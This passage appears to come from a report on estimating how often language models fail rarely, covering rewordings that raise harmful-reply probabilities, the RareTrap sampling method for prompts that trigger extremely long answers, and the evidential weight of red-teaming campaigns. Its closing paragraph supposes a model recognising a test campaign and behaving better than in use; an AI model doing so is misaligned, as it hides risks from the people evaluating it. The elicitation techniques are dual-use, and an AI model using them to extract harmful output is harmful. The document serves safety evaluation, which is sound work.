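An elicitation probability applies only to the exact prompt it was measured on. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, keeping the meaning. The rewording often changed the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. For Phi-4, rewording one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes raised the probability from about 1 in a million to 19%. For 100 of the requests, drawing 100 samples per prompt from Llama-3.1-8B produced at least one harmful reply to 11% of the originals and 61% of the most dangerous rewordings.

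The paper then uses 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, with good results. It describes a random split, which would put versions of the same request in both groups. If so, the result supports predictions about new wordings of familiar requests but not about new topics.

To turn elicitation probabilities into a rate, an evaluator must average them over a distribution of prompts. OpenAI's deployment simulation takes its prompts from recent conversations, which is the most direct way to approximate P. However, 100,000 replayed conversations without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of 3 in 100,000.

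Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, define a prompt distribution of their own instead. Their method, RareTrap, turns random numbers into strings of 40 tokens, using the way a small language model represents words. It then looks for prompts that make the tested model write extremely long or repetitive answers, which waste computing power. It requires only the model's answers, and it splits a rare event into less rare steps:

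1. Draw 1,000 random prompts and record the length of each answer.
2. Keep the 100 prompts with the longest answers, and use the shortest of those answers as a threshold.
3. Generate 900 variations on these prompts, rejecting any whose answer falls below the threshold.
4. Repeat until at least a tenth of the answers reach the target length.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, the thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and 33.5% of the last group reached the target of 20,000. One in 10 of each group reached the next threshold, so the probability of reaching the target is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. The method used 3,700 prompts, and direct sampling with the same number would have found about one such answer.

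The researchers ran RareTrap on several open models with two prompt distributions, one using the tested model's own representation of words and the other using the representation from Qwen3-0.6B, a small model.

| Tested model | Chance of an answer of 20,000 tokens, prompts from its own representation | Chance of an answer of 20,000 tokens, prompts from Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 54.5% | 0.9% |
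| GPT-OSS-20B | 30.5% | 1.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 1.9% | 9.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.3% | 0.4% |

The probability for the same Nemotron model changed by a factor of about 60, while Mistral's changed in the opposite direction. The models can be ranked only by the second column, and only for the prompts used there, because each model faced different prompts in the first column.

Eshra and colleagues ask readers to treat the probabilities as "controlled reference measures, not as estimates of deployment prevalence". A user is unlikely to type 40 randomly chosen tokens, and for Sonnet 4.6 the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts. The researchers argue that a well-behaved model should rarely fail under any such reference distribution, so a high probability of failure is still a warning. They found that RareTrap agreed closely with direct sampling in four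 set-ups, but they do not claim it is accurate for probabilities far below the range they checked.

### Searching for failures directly

In a targeted stress test, testers or optimisation programs revise prompts until one makes the model fail. This is often the only practical way to find a very rare failure, and reproducing the failure proves that the model can fail that way. A benchmark result with no failures does not prove that the model cannot fail, because a model that fails extremely rarely would usually pass too.

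An adversarial search doesn't measure how often a model fails in use, because it deliberately favours prompts that cause failures, and nobody knows by how much. If testers find 30 successful jailbreaks in a week, the number reflects their skill and effort as well as the model. Jones and colleagues point out that a search may also find failures too rare ever to occur in use, or miss common ones because it covered the wrong prompts or ended too early.

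After testers find a failure, a developer can sometimes use logs to estimate how often it occurs in use. If logs show that 1 conversation in a million contains a request like the one the testers found, and the model fails on 30% of such requests, this kind of failure occurs in about 3 of every 10 million conversations. The estimate covers only that kind of request.

A search that finds no failures is informative only if it would probably have found one in an unsafe model and none in a safe one. In Kaur's illustration, a red-teaming campaign would find a failure in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it finds none, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If unsafe models fail on 1 in 1,000 prompts and safe ones on 1 in 2,000, a passive benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to lower the odds as much. A high success rate against unsafe models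 is not enough, because a campaign that would also find a failure in 90% of safe models provides no evidence when it finds none.

A campaign in which testers choose each prompt in light of the previous reply counts as one trial, however many prompts it includes. To estimate how often such a campaign exposes an unsafe model, developers need to run it on a model known to have the dangerous behaviour. If the model under test recognises the campaign and behaves better than it would in use, that rate overstates the chance of exposing it, and a campaign that finds no failures is weaker evidence of safety than the rate suggests.
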